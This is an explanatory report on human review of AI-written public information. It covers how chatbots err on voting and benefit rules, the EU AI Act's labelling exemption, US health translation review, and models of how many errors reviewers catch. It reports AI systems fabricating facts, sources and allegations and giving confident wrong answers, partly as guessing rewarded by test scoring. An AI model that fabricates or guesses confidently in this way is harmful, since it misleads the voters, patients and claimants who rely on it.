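# Human review of AI-written public information and what it does for quality and safety

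## What human review of AI-written public information involves

In human review of AI-written public information, a person checks what an AI system has written or translated for the public. Governments, newsrooms, health services and advice charities treat this as their usual safeguard when they use language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to draft news, answer questions or translate notices. To count as review, the person must examine the substance of the output and have the power to approve, change or reject it. A spelling check does not count, nor does a glance from someone who cannot stop publication.

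Public information is information offered to the public, or to one member of it, to act on, such as news, voting rules, health advice, benefit rules, legal guidance and emergency warnings. The stakes are high when a mistake could damage a person's health or cause them to lose money, their liberty, a vote or a legal right. They are lower for a museum's opening hours, which are also public information, because an error there leads to a wasted trip.

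Storm warnings are high-stakes public information. Almost 69 million US residents speak a language other than English at home (Yoksoulian, 2026, *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings*), but for a long time warnings came almost only in English. *NWS Product Translations* describes the National Weather Service's current procedure, in which forecasters issue the English text, AI models translate it automatically, and the public can read the translation almost at once. Professional translators and bilingual forecasters trained the models, but the listed steps don't include checking each translation. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, agency officials and outside groups have told congressional auditors that the translations need human review.

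Wrong information about voter registration carries a different risk, that someone loses the chance to vote. PBS News' *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reported that in early 2024 four of five chatbots answered that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before Election Day. Nevada has allowed registration on Election Day since 2019, so a voter who believed the answer might have stayed at home. In a translated medicine instruction, a single word can make the instruction unsafe. If the English word "once" is left in a Spanish label, the patient reads it as the Spanish word for "eleven".

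### How fluent text comes out wrong

A language model produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It learns what is likely from a large body of writing that ends at some date, so later rule changes are missing from it. The basic process doesn't include looking up whether a statement is true, so a false deadline can read as well as a correct one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the result statistically. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, so a model that hasn't seen it often enough can only produce something that looks like a birthday. They show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect a newly trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A small county's filing deadline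 is probably more like a birthday than like spelling.

Later training should remove such errors, but the usual scoring works against it. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a confidence level stated in the question. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing lowers the expected score when the model's chance of being right is below 90%.

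This guessing produces fabricated facts, quotations and sources, which many people call hallucinations. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, they got three different titles, all plausible and all wrong. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, regards such errors as structurally inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects that view, arguing that a model can decline to answer when uncertain. For a public service, this disagreement matters less than it seems to, because somebody still has to deal with the questions the system declines.

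The common remedy is retrieval. The system searches a set of documents, such as official web pages, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 4,097 multiple-choice questions drawn from 576 government web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia. Letting the models search several times raised accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points over answering from memory. A single fixed retrieval raised it by less than one point.

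The best of the ten models scored 78%. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged about 93% on a sample of 150 questions. These scores don't measure how often an ordinary answer is wrong, because each question required the exact set of correct options out of eight. All ten models were available by May 2026, and newer ones may do better. Human reviewers also have a search engine but usually less time, and even these careful volunteers missed about 7%.

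Liu and colleagues then traced the causes of the failures by giving each model the right page and asking again. Averaged across the models, 34.5% of failures occurred when the model had not searched, and another 37.6% when it had searched but not reached the right page. Depending on the model, between 2.3% and 4.8% of failures persisted even when it was given the right page. In one of these, the model quoted the page word for word and still chose a wrong answer.

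Retrieval can also bring back bad material. Shao gives the example of Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The retrieved documents may also not cover the point. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) includes a case where the retrieved text dealt with the year 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the answer used that omission as evidence that no fundraising took place. Similarly, a benefits page that doesn't mention students could lead to a student getting a confident "no".

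### The errors a reviewer faces

The fullest recent evidence on these errors comes from voting questions. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% had the main point right but left out something a voter would need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. The researchers chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed, so the national error rate is probably lower.

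AI-written text can contain fabricated details, some of which any local reader could catch. In January 2026, a Weather Service office in Montana posted a wind forecast for Idaho with a map showing the towns of "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". Neither town exists, and the agency confirmed that generative AI caused the errors, as Mellen reported in *'Whata Bod'*. An invented form number or document requirement is much harder to spot because it looks like a real one.

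To catch a wrong number or date, a reviewer has to compare each figure with the source. Meta's chatbot, for example, twice gave Election Day 2026 as November 4 instead of November 3. Outdated rules are harder to catch because they often match a real official text. Five of the six chatbots said Arizona voters had five business days after the election to fix a signature that officials could not match. That had once been the law, but the limit for 2026 was five calendar days, so a voter who trusted the answer could have turned up two days late. A reviewer who checks such an answer against an old page that is still online will confirm the mistake.

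The text can also omit something the reader needs, such as an exception or a deadline. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identifier on a mail ballot, but in 2026 a ballot without it could still count if the signature matched. When asked directly about this rule, the chatbots mentioned the signature fallback in 10 of 12 answers. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the requirement nine times and the fallback only four times. Every sentence in such an answer may be true, so checking each one may not reveal the omission. To grade the answers, de la Fuente and colleagues first had to write out what a complete answer would contain.

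Omission may also be the error that remains as models improve. States United's *AI and Elections* covers two AI tools whose error rates fell to zero when the group retested them in three states in 2026. But CyberScoop reported that 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete.

Catching mistranslations takes a reviewer who reads both languages and knows the subject. Some of the Spanish answers confused polling places with county election offices, an error that a fluent speaker who doesn't know about elections might well miss. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, though most of the drop came from missing details.

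Last, a rule that is true in general can be wrong for the person asking. An Ohio voter who has moved and missed the deadline for updating an address may still be able to vote, but where they can vote and what happens to a ballot cast in the wrong place depend on their circumstances. Seven of 12 answers about this situation were outdated or wrong, often because they oversimplified the conditions. To catch such errors, a reviewer has to know the details of the case as well as the rule.

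### Where a person can stand

In an invented example, a woman who receives an allowance for looking after her father asks the benefits office whether she can accept a part-time job at £190 a week. The AI draft reads: "Yes, you can work, but your allowance will stop if you earn more than £180 a week." But the limit rose to £200 in April, and the draft omits her duty to report the job within 14 days. If she relies on the draft, she may turn down a job she was free to take, or take it without reporting it and end up owing the office money.

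A person can approve the material the system draws on before the woman asks her question. An official who goes through the source pages in spring would find the old £180 page and take it down. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend this kind of clean-up to election offices, whose stale pages and old PDFs can feed straight into chatbot answers. The clean-up happens before any AI output exists, so strictly speaking it is not review of one. It becomes review if the AI drafts a stock answer on working while claiming, an official corrects and approves it, and the system can send only that answer on the subject. The woman would then get the right limit and the reporting rule. But nobody would have looked at her own situation, and the approved answer may not fit if she is self-employed.

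In review before release, someone checks every item before anyone relies on it. An adviser reads the woman's question beside the draft, opens the current rules, changes £180 to £200 and adds the 14 days. Only this arrangement reliably ensures that a person checks the draft before she reads it, but it takes staff time and makes her wait. It also depends on the adviser opening the rules. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An adviser who has just approved forty correct drafts may well let £180 through, because the figure was right last year and the sentence reads well.

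Review after release covers answers that people have already seen or used. The woman gets her answer within seconds, and staff later check a sample of answers, or those that users or software have flagged. A sample of one in fifty will probably miss hers, but it will soon catch a wrong limit that has gone out to hundreds of people. The office can then correct the page for later users, and warn her too if it kept her contact details. For a live chatbot such as the British government's GOV.UK Chat, this is often the only practical check on individual answers. Liu and colleagues cite figures showing that chatbots at three US agencies, including the tax service, have handled more than 70 million interactions.

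Escalation sends some questions to a person and lets the AI's answers to the rest go out without review. The system might pass on any question about self-employment, or any question for which it finds no clear source, and an adviser then answers with or without the AI's draft. Liu and colleagues suggest this for questions that models get wrong even when given the right page, though they did not test it. How well escalation works depends on what triggers it. The woman's question is ordinary and the draft expresses no uncertainty, so it would probably go out without review. De la Fuente and colleagues found that definite answers to conditional questions, with no hint that the answer might vary, were a recurring fault. A service that escalates only when the model's output expresses uncertainty will miss those answers.

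### What review should bring, and what would show it

Organisations expect four things from review, and each needs its own proof.

| Expected benefit | What would show it | What people can mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | Experts mark the same items before and after review against a prepared answer, and also count correct drafts that reviewers spoiled | A large number of edits |
| Less harm | People who received reviewed information miss fewer deadlines, run up fewer debts or suffer fewer injuries than similar people who received it unreviewed | A lower error count, when the errors that remain are the dangerous ones |
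| Someone accountable | A named person or organisation could have stopped the text and answers for it afterwards | A line saying that staff checked it |
| Public trust | People who know about the review rely on the information more, and have good reason to | A poll in which people say they want review |

Human review can provide some of these benefits without others. A newspaper that accepts editorial responsibility is legally accountable for what it publishes, even if its editor caught no errors. Review that removes few errors could still raise readers' trust, which would leave them worse off because they would read less critically.

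The evidence on these points varies a lot in strength. Laws and codes show what institutions require and why, but they don't prove that the requirements work. Theory can show how many errors remain at a given detection rate, but not what that rate is. Experiments can measure it because the researchers know in advance which items are wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, for instance, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from corporate emissions reports. However, spotting a wrong figure in a table is quite different from spotting a missing exception in a benefits letter, and much of the experimental work studies doctors, teachers or data annotators rather than people who check public information.

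Quality comparisons are more reliable when the judges do not know which texts a person has reviewed, since they cannot favour the human version. Services in daily use provide evidence from real questions and real staff, but few run the same questions without review, so it is hard to tell how much the reviewer contributed. Reports of published mistakes show that an error can get past a reviewer, or that nobody reviewed the text. They are the weakest guide to how often this happens, because the mistakes that reviewers catch seldom make the news.

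## What laws, editorial codes and the public ask for, and why

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI wrote or altered text that they publish to inform people about a matter of public interest. They do not have to disclose this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, which means being legally answerable for what appears.

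So Article 50(4) doesn't require anyone to check AI text. A website can publish a thousand unread AI articles a day if it labels them, and has to review only those it publishes without a label. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) put the maximum fine for doing neither at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. The guidelines, dated 20 July 2026, aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Article means. But they give an unusually detailed official account of what a human check on AI text has to involve.

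The Commission wants the AI Act's transparency rules to reduce deception, misinformation, fraud and manipulation at scale, and to protect trust in what people read. Readers who know that a text came from AI can decide how far to rely on it. Given these aims, exempting reviewed text makes sense only if review makes the text less likely to mislead, or if having someone answer for it is enough protection. Error counts could show whether review makes text less misleading, but they have much less bearing on whether someone should answer for it.

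### Which texts need a label

Under the guidelines, text counts as published when a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated readers can access it. The Commission reads "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, justice, public health, consumer safety and the environment.

| AI-written text | Treatment under Article 50(4) |
|---|---|
| A storm warning on a meteorological institute's social media profile, which nobody has checked | Needs a label |
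| A public safety warning that an official approves before it goes out, with the civil protection agency responsible for it | No label |
| A police warning about a terrorist threat, unchecked, where the law authorises this use of AI to prevent crime | No label |
| A summary of a newspaper article, under the editor-in-chief's control and the publisher's legal responsibility | No label |
| Articles that a second AI system edits and a person checks only for grammar | Need a label |
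| A chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see | Outside the rule |

The storm warning and the safety warning could have the same wording and be equally dangerous if wrong, but an official approved only one of them. The police warning is exempt from the label for a reason unrelated to review, so a high-stakes text can reach the public with neither a review nor a label.

The last row excludes most of what chatbots do. If the benefits office in the earlier example had been in the EU, Article 50(4) would not have covered its answer to the woman who wanted a part-time job, because only she saw it. The rule would have covered a public web page with the same outdated £180 limit. A separate part of Article 50 requires chatbot makers to let users know they are dealing with AI. The law firm DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) adds that systems giving health, legal or financial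 guidance may need to repeat this notice from time to time. A repeated notice would remind the woman that AI had written her answer, but it would not correct the outdated limit.

### What counts as a check

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can in practice approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including its facts and the reliability of its sources. Article 50(4) requires one or the other. Read literally, it could be satisfied by a knowledgeable reviewer who cannot stop publication, provided that someone else holds editorial responsibility.

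Correcting spelling or grammar isn't enough to count as human review, and neither is quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content. An editorial policy isn't enough by itself. Automated review doesn't count either, so a publisher can't replace the human check with a second AI system, however good it is at finding errors.

The exemption also lapses if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off. For example, if an editor approves a notice about mail ballots and an AI tool then shortens it for mobile phones, dropping the exception for late signatures, voters read a version that no person has checked.

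Requiring reviewers to have relevant knowledge should help with errors like those in the Spanish voting answers, but these requirements all concern procedure. The Commission sets no limit on the errors that may remain, and a reviewer who verifies five figures and overlooks the sixth has still fact-checked the text. DLA Piper writes that review counts only if the reviewer has the information and time to judge the content. That condition is sensible, but the guidelines' points on human review (133 to 138) don't mention time. An authority acting against a publisher whose editor approves sixty articles an hour would have to argue that such approval is "cursory".

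### Proving that a check took place

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission also published a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which organisations can sign to show that they comply. According to the Code, six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere, and it adds no duties to those in the Act. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, judged the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July. Signing doesn't prove compliance, but authorities will concentrate on whether the signatory follows the Code and may take that into account when they set a fine. Organisations that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

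According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the Code lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards for human review. Other signatories, such as a ministry or a health charity, commit to having a policy for review before publication and a person or body with editorial responsibility. The policy must name that person or body and describe the staff and procedures assigned to the work, but it doesn't have to record individual checks.

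An earlier version would also have required publishers who wanted the exemption to record the date of approval and keep a reference to the final text. The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* that such duties would allow indirect government oversight of editorial decisions. Both countries' constitutions protect press freedom, and the unions argued that existing law and press ethics already regulate editorial control. They wanted authorities to presume that a news outlet that accepts legal responsibility also exercises control.

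The final Code requires neither an approval date nor a record of the approved version. The unions had a strong case on press freedom, because a government that can demand the approval history of a critical article can use it to put pressure on the editor. But an approval date would help to show that the check came before publication, and a record of the approved version would show whether AI had changed the text afterwards. Without them, an authority looking into a disputed article may find only a policy and a list of staff, and the Commission's own guidelines state that a policy alone isn't enough. Publishers can still keep fuller records, and some probably will for their own protection.

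The unions also wrote that the risk of harm is already much lower where editorial media work within this framework of responsibility. They may be right, but their letter contains no figures to support the claim.

### Translations in US health care

US health law takes a firmer line on machine translation. For important texts it requires the check itself, and a label is no substitute. The rule, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), appears in the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

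- the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to a health programme;
- accuracy is essential;
- the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

A consent form and many letters about insurance cover would meet all of these conditions. The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes. It applies to hospitals, insurers, state health departments and others. The National Health Law Program (2025) says it covers virtually all organisations operating in the health care system.

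*Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights in the US federal health department, gives accuracy as the purpose of the check and explains who may carry it out. A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in both written languages, be able to handle specialised vocabulary without additions or omissions, and follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. An employee's own word that they speak good Spanish is not enough. These criteria are more specific than the "relevant knowledge" that the EU guidelines call for, and easier to verify.

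Critical texts need review before release, but the letter allows the check to come later in an emergency. An ambulance crew with no interpreter may use machine translation to speak to a patient, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. By then the patient has acted on the words, so the check can only correct a mistake or limit its effects. For texts where the rule doesn't require review, the office advises organisations to warn patients that the translation may contain errors.

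A court decision in October 2025 raised doubts about how much of the 2024 regulation survives. LeadingAge (2026), an association of elder-care providers, reports that the parts struck down in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* were those that extended the definition of sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) describes the ruling the same way. Neither account lists the translation clause among the parts struck down, and the eCFR still included it on 20 July 2026.

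When the department first proposed the clause, *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*, an article in the translation trade outlet Slator, linked the proposal to a 2021 study of Google Translate in emergency rooms. Current systems are a good deal better, so researchers have to measure afresh how much a translator adds in 2026. The clause also covers only health programmes. It doesn't apply to the National Weather Service's automatic translations of storm warnings, although a mistranslated tornado warning could be just as dangerous as a mistranslated prescription.

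### How New York dropped its oversight duty

A New York bill on AI in the news first made human oversight compulsory, but the version that passed in June 2026 deals only with labels, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblywoman Nily Rozic introduced the bill, the FAIR News Act, that February. The New York State Assembly's summary of an early version, *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act*, lists "oversight of AI systems" alongside disclosure and workplace protections.

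New York's FAIR News Act passed the Senate 53 to 7 and the Assembly 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The bill would require news organisations to label content that AI had "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* (2026) also mentions safeguards for journalists' sources. On that point it conflicts with the accounts of the Ethics and Journalism Initiative and the state's broadcasters, who followed the bill closely because they opposed it.

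The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* describes an exemption in the state's law for anything eligible for copyright. The broadcasters expect the law to have little practical effect because the exemption covers nearly everything they air. They still object that a station could be liable for an accurate story because of the tool it used, or for an outside supplier's item that the station didn't know AI had written. The EU rule partly addresses this by letting a publisher omit the label if it fact-checks the item and takes responsibility for it. New York's exemption depends on copyright, so checking a story thoroughly wouldn't by itself remove the duty to label it.

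Other critics focus on free speech. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the bill would make news organisations adopt the government's preferred message, and that courts could halt publication of material they judged non-compliant. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that the bill would burden the smallest outlets most. Supporters such as Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA, the journalists' union, reply that newsrooms can now change their own AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them.

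Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill, and no decision seems to have been reported by early December. The bill is likely to be confused with another AI bill, which Hochul vetoed on 20 November. That bill would have made AI platforms warn users that the answers they get may be inaccurate (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Its two sponsors wrote it after Meta's AI fabricated sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators, including them. Hochul called it inflexible and said it might breach free-speech protections because it would also have covered artistic work that nobody takes as fact.

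New York's legislators settled on a notice to the reader both for chatbot answers, in the vetoed bill, and for news, in the FAIR News Act, although news can usually be reviewed before release and chatbot answers seldom can. A notice is easy to add, and officials can easily check that it is there. But it leaves the job of checking the content to readers, who are often the least able to do it.

### Newsroom policies and what readers say they want

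Most newsrooms that use AI work under rules they wrote themselves. Reuters, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and *The Guardian* had released guidelines by the summer of 2023, and many others have followed. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative finds that these guidelines overlap a good deal, but that few standards apply across the industry. Each newsroom judges its own breaches, and editors revise the rules as new uses of AI appear. In the United States, the strongest protections of the past two years have come from union contracts, which bind the employer, unlike published policies.

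Schleuss argues for human checking on grounds of accuracy, and adds that language models struggle with duties such as protecting a source. A reviewer may be the only person who knows that a seemingly harmless detail would identify someone, and comparing the text with official documents would not reveal the problem.

In Europe these private policies now carry some legal weight. Under the Code, a news publisher can use its existing standards, without writing new ones, to show that it meets the conditions for leaving out the label. This rewards newspapers with serious procedures, but it could also reward those whose procedures are good only on paper.

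The public seems to want rules for how newsrooms use AI. In a 2025 report by Trusting News, a group that works with newsrooms on audience trust, more than 60% of respondents said news organisations should use AI only if they set clear ethical guidelines and policies. This does not establish that they want human review, because the question was about policies, and a policy can allow unreviewed AI text. The figure also doesn't show whether people would trust an AI-written story more if an editor had checked it, or whether that extra trust would be justified.

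The EU rule makes that last matter harder to settle, because a reviewed text needs no label. Unless the publisher chooses to tell them, readers of a checked AI article don't know that AI wrote it or that a person reviewed it. They can look up who holds editorial responsibility, since the Commission asks publishers to make those contact details easy to find. But they can't trust the article more because it was reviewed, or less because AI wrote it. Any gain in trust has to come from the reputation for accuracy that the publisher builds over time.

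### Reasons that hold even if review catches little

The argument from accuracy depends on how well review works. If translators miss most of the dangerous errors in machine-translated medical letters, or introduce new ones by "correcting" passages that were right, the US health rule adds expense and delay without achieving the accuracy it is meant to ensure. The delay itself matters, because a patient who waits a week for a checked translation may be worse off than one who gets a slightly flawed version the same day. The rule's aim of equal treatment also depends on how well review works, because people with limited English are not treated equally if their letters are still less reliable than the English ones after checking.

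Evidence that reviewers miss errors does less to weaken the argument for review based on accountability. When an official approves a safety warning and a named agency answers for it, people who follow bad advice know where to complain, and someone has the duty and the power to issue a correction. This is valuable even if the official noticed nothing wrong. However, accountability doesn't require a person to read every item. A benefits office could accept full responsibility for an unreviewed chatbot, pay for the damage its errors cause, and correct its source pages when complaints come in. The AI Act lists editorial responsibility as a condition separate from review.

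The wrong person can also be held responsible. An adviser who has ninety seconds for each answer has little control over what goes out, and academic critics of oversight rules worry that such a reviewer takes the blame for the managers who chose the system. The EU guidelines reduce this risk by placing editorial responsibility with whoever holds ultimate legal responsibility, which may be the publishing company or an editorial board.

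Legal liability gives organisations a reason to review that has very little to do with catching errors. Article 50(4) penalises publishing an unchecked story without a label, even if the story is correct, but does not penalise errors in a story that was properly fact-checked. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection, still apply to the content. But a publisher thinking only of Article 50(4) would look for the least demanding check that qualifies, so the exclusion of superficial checks matters a great deal, and the lack of records weakens it.

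Public expectation is the hardest of these reasons to judge, because people may want human review for different reasons. Some may feel that a public body owes them a person's attention when it writes about their health or their benefits, and evidence about how many mistakes reviewers catch wouldn't change that view. Others probably assume that a person who checks a text will find its mistakes, so their case for review depends on how many the reviewer actually catches.

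## How much error a check can remove in theory

Reviewers can introduce mistakes as well as catch them, so an estimate of what review achieves has to count both. For example, an adviser who remembers last year's rule may change a correct £200 limit back to £180. A simple estimate needs three numbers. The initial error rate, p, is the share of drafts that are wrong before review. The catch rate, d, is the share of those wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects. The false correction rate, f, is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer makes wrong.

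The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the wrong drafts, which leaves p(1 − d) of all drafts wrong. Correct drafts make up 1 − p of the total, and the reviewer spoils a share f of them, which adds (1 − p)f. So:

Remaining error = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Suppose an office reviews 10,000 drafts with a catch rate of 30% and a false correction rate of 1%. These values are hypothetical.

| | If 10% of drafts are wrong | If 2% of drafts are wrong |
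|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts put right | 300 | 60 |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 90 | 98 |
| Wrong after review | 790 | 238 |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns. But when the AI makes fewer mistakes, the reviewer has fewer to catch and slightly more correct drafts to spoil, so the check adds 38 errors instead of removing 210.

Review lowers the number of errors only if the reviewer fixes more drafts than they spoil, that is, if pd is greater than (1 − p)f. The break-even error rate is f/(f + d), which here is 0.01/0.31, or about 3.2%. If the share of wrong drafts is below that, this reviewer adds more errors than they remove.

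A better reviewer lowers the break-even point. Doubling the catch rate (d) to 60% brings it to 1.6%, and so does halving the false correction rate (f) to 0.5%, because the break-even point depends only on the ratio of d to f. If an office's AI is wrong in 0.5% of drafts, review reduces errors only when the reviewer's catch rate is more than 199 times their false correction rate. At a 30% catch rate, that means fewer than about one false correction in every 660 correct drafts. A manager could probably get closer to that rate by asking reviewers to point to the current rule before they change anything.

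A reviewer who never makes a draft worse always helps a little, but can remove only the errors they catch. If they catch 30% of the 1,000 errors, at least 700 remain.

### Weighing errors by the harm they do

A plain count of errors gives a wrong opening time the same weight as a wrong medicine dose. If errors are weighted by harm instead, review does more good than damage when p × d × (average harm of the errors caught) exceeds (1 − p) × f × (average harm of the errors introduced).

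Suppose that 20 of the 200 wrong drafts in the second column are dangerous and do 100 units of harm each, while the other 180 contain minor errors that do one unit each. The total harm before review is 2,180 units. Suppose also that the reviewer's 60 catches include 16 of the dangerous drafts, and that all 98 false corrections introduce minor errors. Four dangerous errors and 234 minor ones then remain, which do 634 units of harm. Review has reduced the harm by 71%, even though the number of errors has risen by 19%, from 200 to 238.

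The result depends heavily on which errors the reviewer finds. If all 60 catches are minor errors, the harm rises slightly, to 2,218 units, even though the catch rate is the same. If the reviewer finds the 16 dangerous drafts but ten of the 98 false corrections are dangerous, the harm falls by only about a quarter. Checking doses, deadlines and sums of money most carefully should help, but it won't reveal a missing exception.

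*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) measures the harm from a missed mistake as the time somebody later spends dealing with it. In its model of AI-assisted work in general, a reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find a mistake that is there and R minutes to repair it, while dealing with a missed one takes c minutes. Checking saves time overall only if the share of wrong drafts is above κ/(c − R). If a mistake takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if missed, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If a missed mistake takes 100 hours to deal with, as a wrongly stopped benefit might, the threshold drops to about 0.08%.

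Lijo's threshold leaves out false corrections because the model treats every repair as sound. It also counts only losses measurable in time, which works better for an overpaid allowance than for a lost vote. Still, it shows why skipping the check can be justified in one service but reckless in another with the same error rate.

### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer misses 70% of the errors and a second, working independently, misses 70% of the rest, both miss 49% of the original errors (0.7 × 0.7). Of the 1,000 wrong drafts, 490 would remain uncorrected, compared with 700 after one reviewer. But the second reviewer also makes false corrections. If that reviewer catches 30% of the first one's false corrections, applying the remaining-error formula twice gives a total of 790 wrong drafts after the first review and about 645 after the second.

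Independence is a strong assumption. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) describes two extremes for someone who looks twice for the same target. If misses happen at random, the share of targets missed both times is the product of the two miss rates. If the searcher always misses the same targets, it is the smaller of the two rates. When both miss rates are 70%, the share missed both times is therefore between 49% and 70%, and at 70% the second look adds nothing.

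Li and colleagues then tested this on a very simple task, in which twenty students looked for a letter T among Ls in 300 displays, each shown twice. Nearly all the misses on these clear displays were random, so a student who missed a target once was no more likely to miss it the second time than to miss any other. This is encouraging for mistakes that a reviewer overlooks, such as a wrong date with the right one beside it, but less relevant to mistakes that the reviewer has no way of seeing.

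Reviewers of public information often share the same blind spots. Suppose 40% of the wrong drafts match an outdated official page, as the old Arizona signature deadline did, and two reviewers both check against that page, so neither can catch those errors. If each finds half of the other 60% at random, each has a catch rate of 30%, just as before. But together they miss 55% of the errors, because they both miss the whole 40% and a quarter of the rest. A third reviewer who checks the same page can't bring the share missed below 40%.

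Shared trust in the machine has a similar effect. If both reviewers have heard that the system is 98% accurate, both will tend to approve the same fluent, plausible paragraph without checking it closely. A reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved the draft, or will look at it next, may check even less carefully. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes one set of visual-search experiments in which having two people search together did not improve detection of rare targets.

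### How many reviewers it takes

A catch rate also depends on how long the reviewer spends on each item. Suppose a national service answers 100,000 questions a day and allows two minutes for each check, or 200,000 minutes of work. One person working seven hours provides 420 minutes, so the service needs about 476 people on duty every day, with no allowance for breaks, leave or sickness. Two minutes is a short time to read the question, open the current rule and compare it with the draft. At five minutes per check, the service needs about 1,190 people.

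*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the general condition that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. When it does, reviewers either skip some items or check all of them more superficially, and they find fewer errors either way. With 100 reviewers, the service in the example could spend 25 seconds on every answer, or it could check 21,000 answers properly and release the other 79,000 unread. If 2% of answers are wrong and reviewers catch 30% of the errors in what they read, the second option stops 126 of the day's 2,000 errors.

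Naito cites evidence that when a promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Patent examination is very different from answering questions about benefits, but both involve comparing a text with a body of documents under time pressure.

Overload can also make a service look better than it is, because managers see only the errors that reviewers catch. If rushed reviewers catch 10% of the 2,000 errors instead of 30%, the log shows 200 corrections a day instead of 600. Anyone reading the log could conclude that the AI had improved, even though the number of wrong answers reaching the public had risen from 1,400 to 1,800.

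Naito calculates that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff adds only 2.6 years before the load exceeds their capacity. Naito wrote the model for fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents and court filings, and calls its central constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. A public chatbot is in much the same position because the office running it doesn't decide how many questions people ask, whereas a newspaper can publish fewer articles.

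### Why better AI can mean a lower catch rate

The arithmetic so far has held d constant as the AI improves. There are several reasons to think it would fall.

One of them involves no carelessness at all. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate keeps checking for as long as the mistakes they are likely to find justify the time. The longer they check, the more likely they are to find a mistake that is there, with diminishing returns. As drafts get better, it makes sense to spend less time on each. With the same values as before (five minutes to find a mistake, ten to repair it and 600 if it gets through), the formulas give these results:

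| Share of drafts that are wrong | Checking time that pays | Catch rate | Share still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

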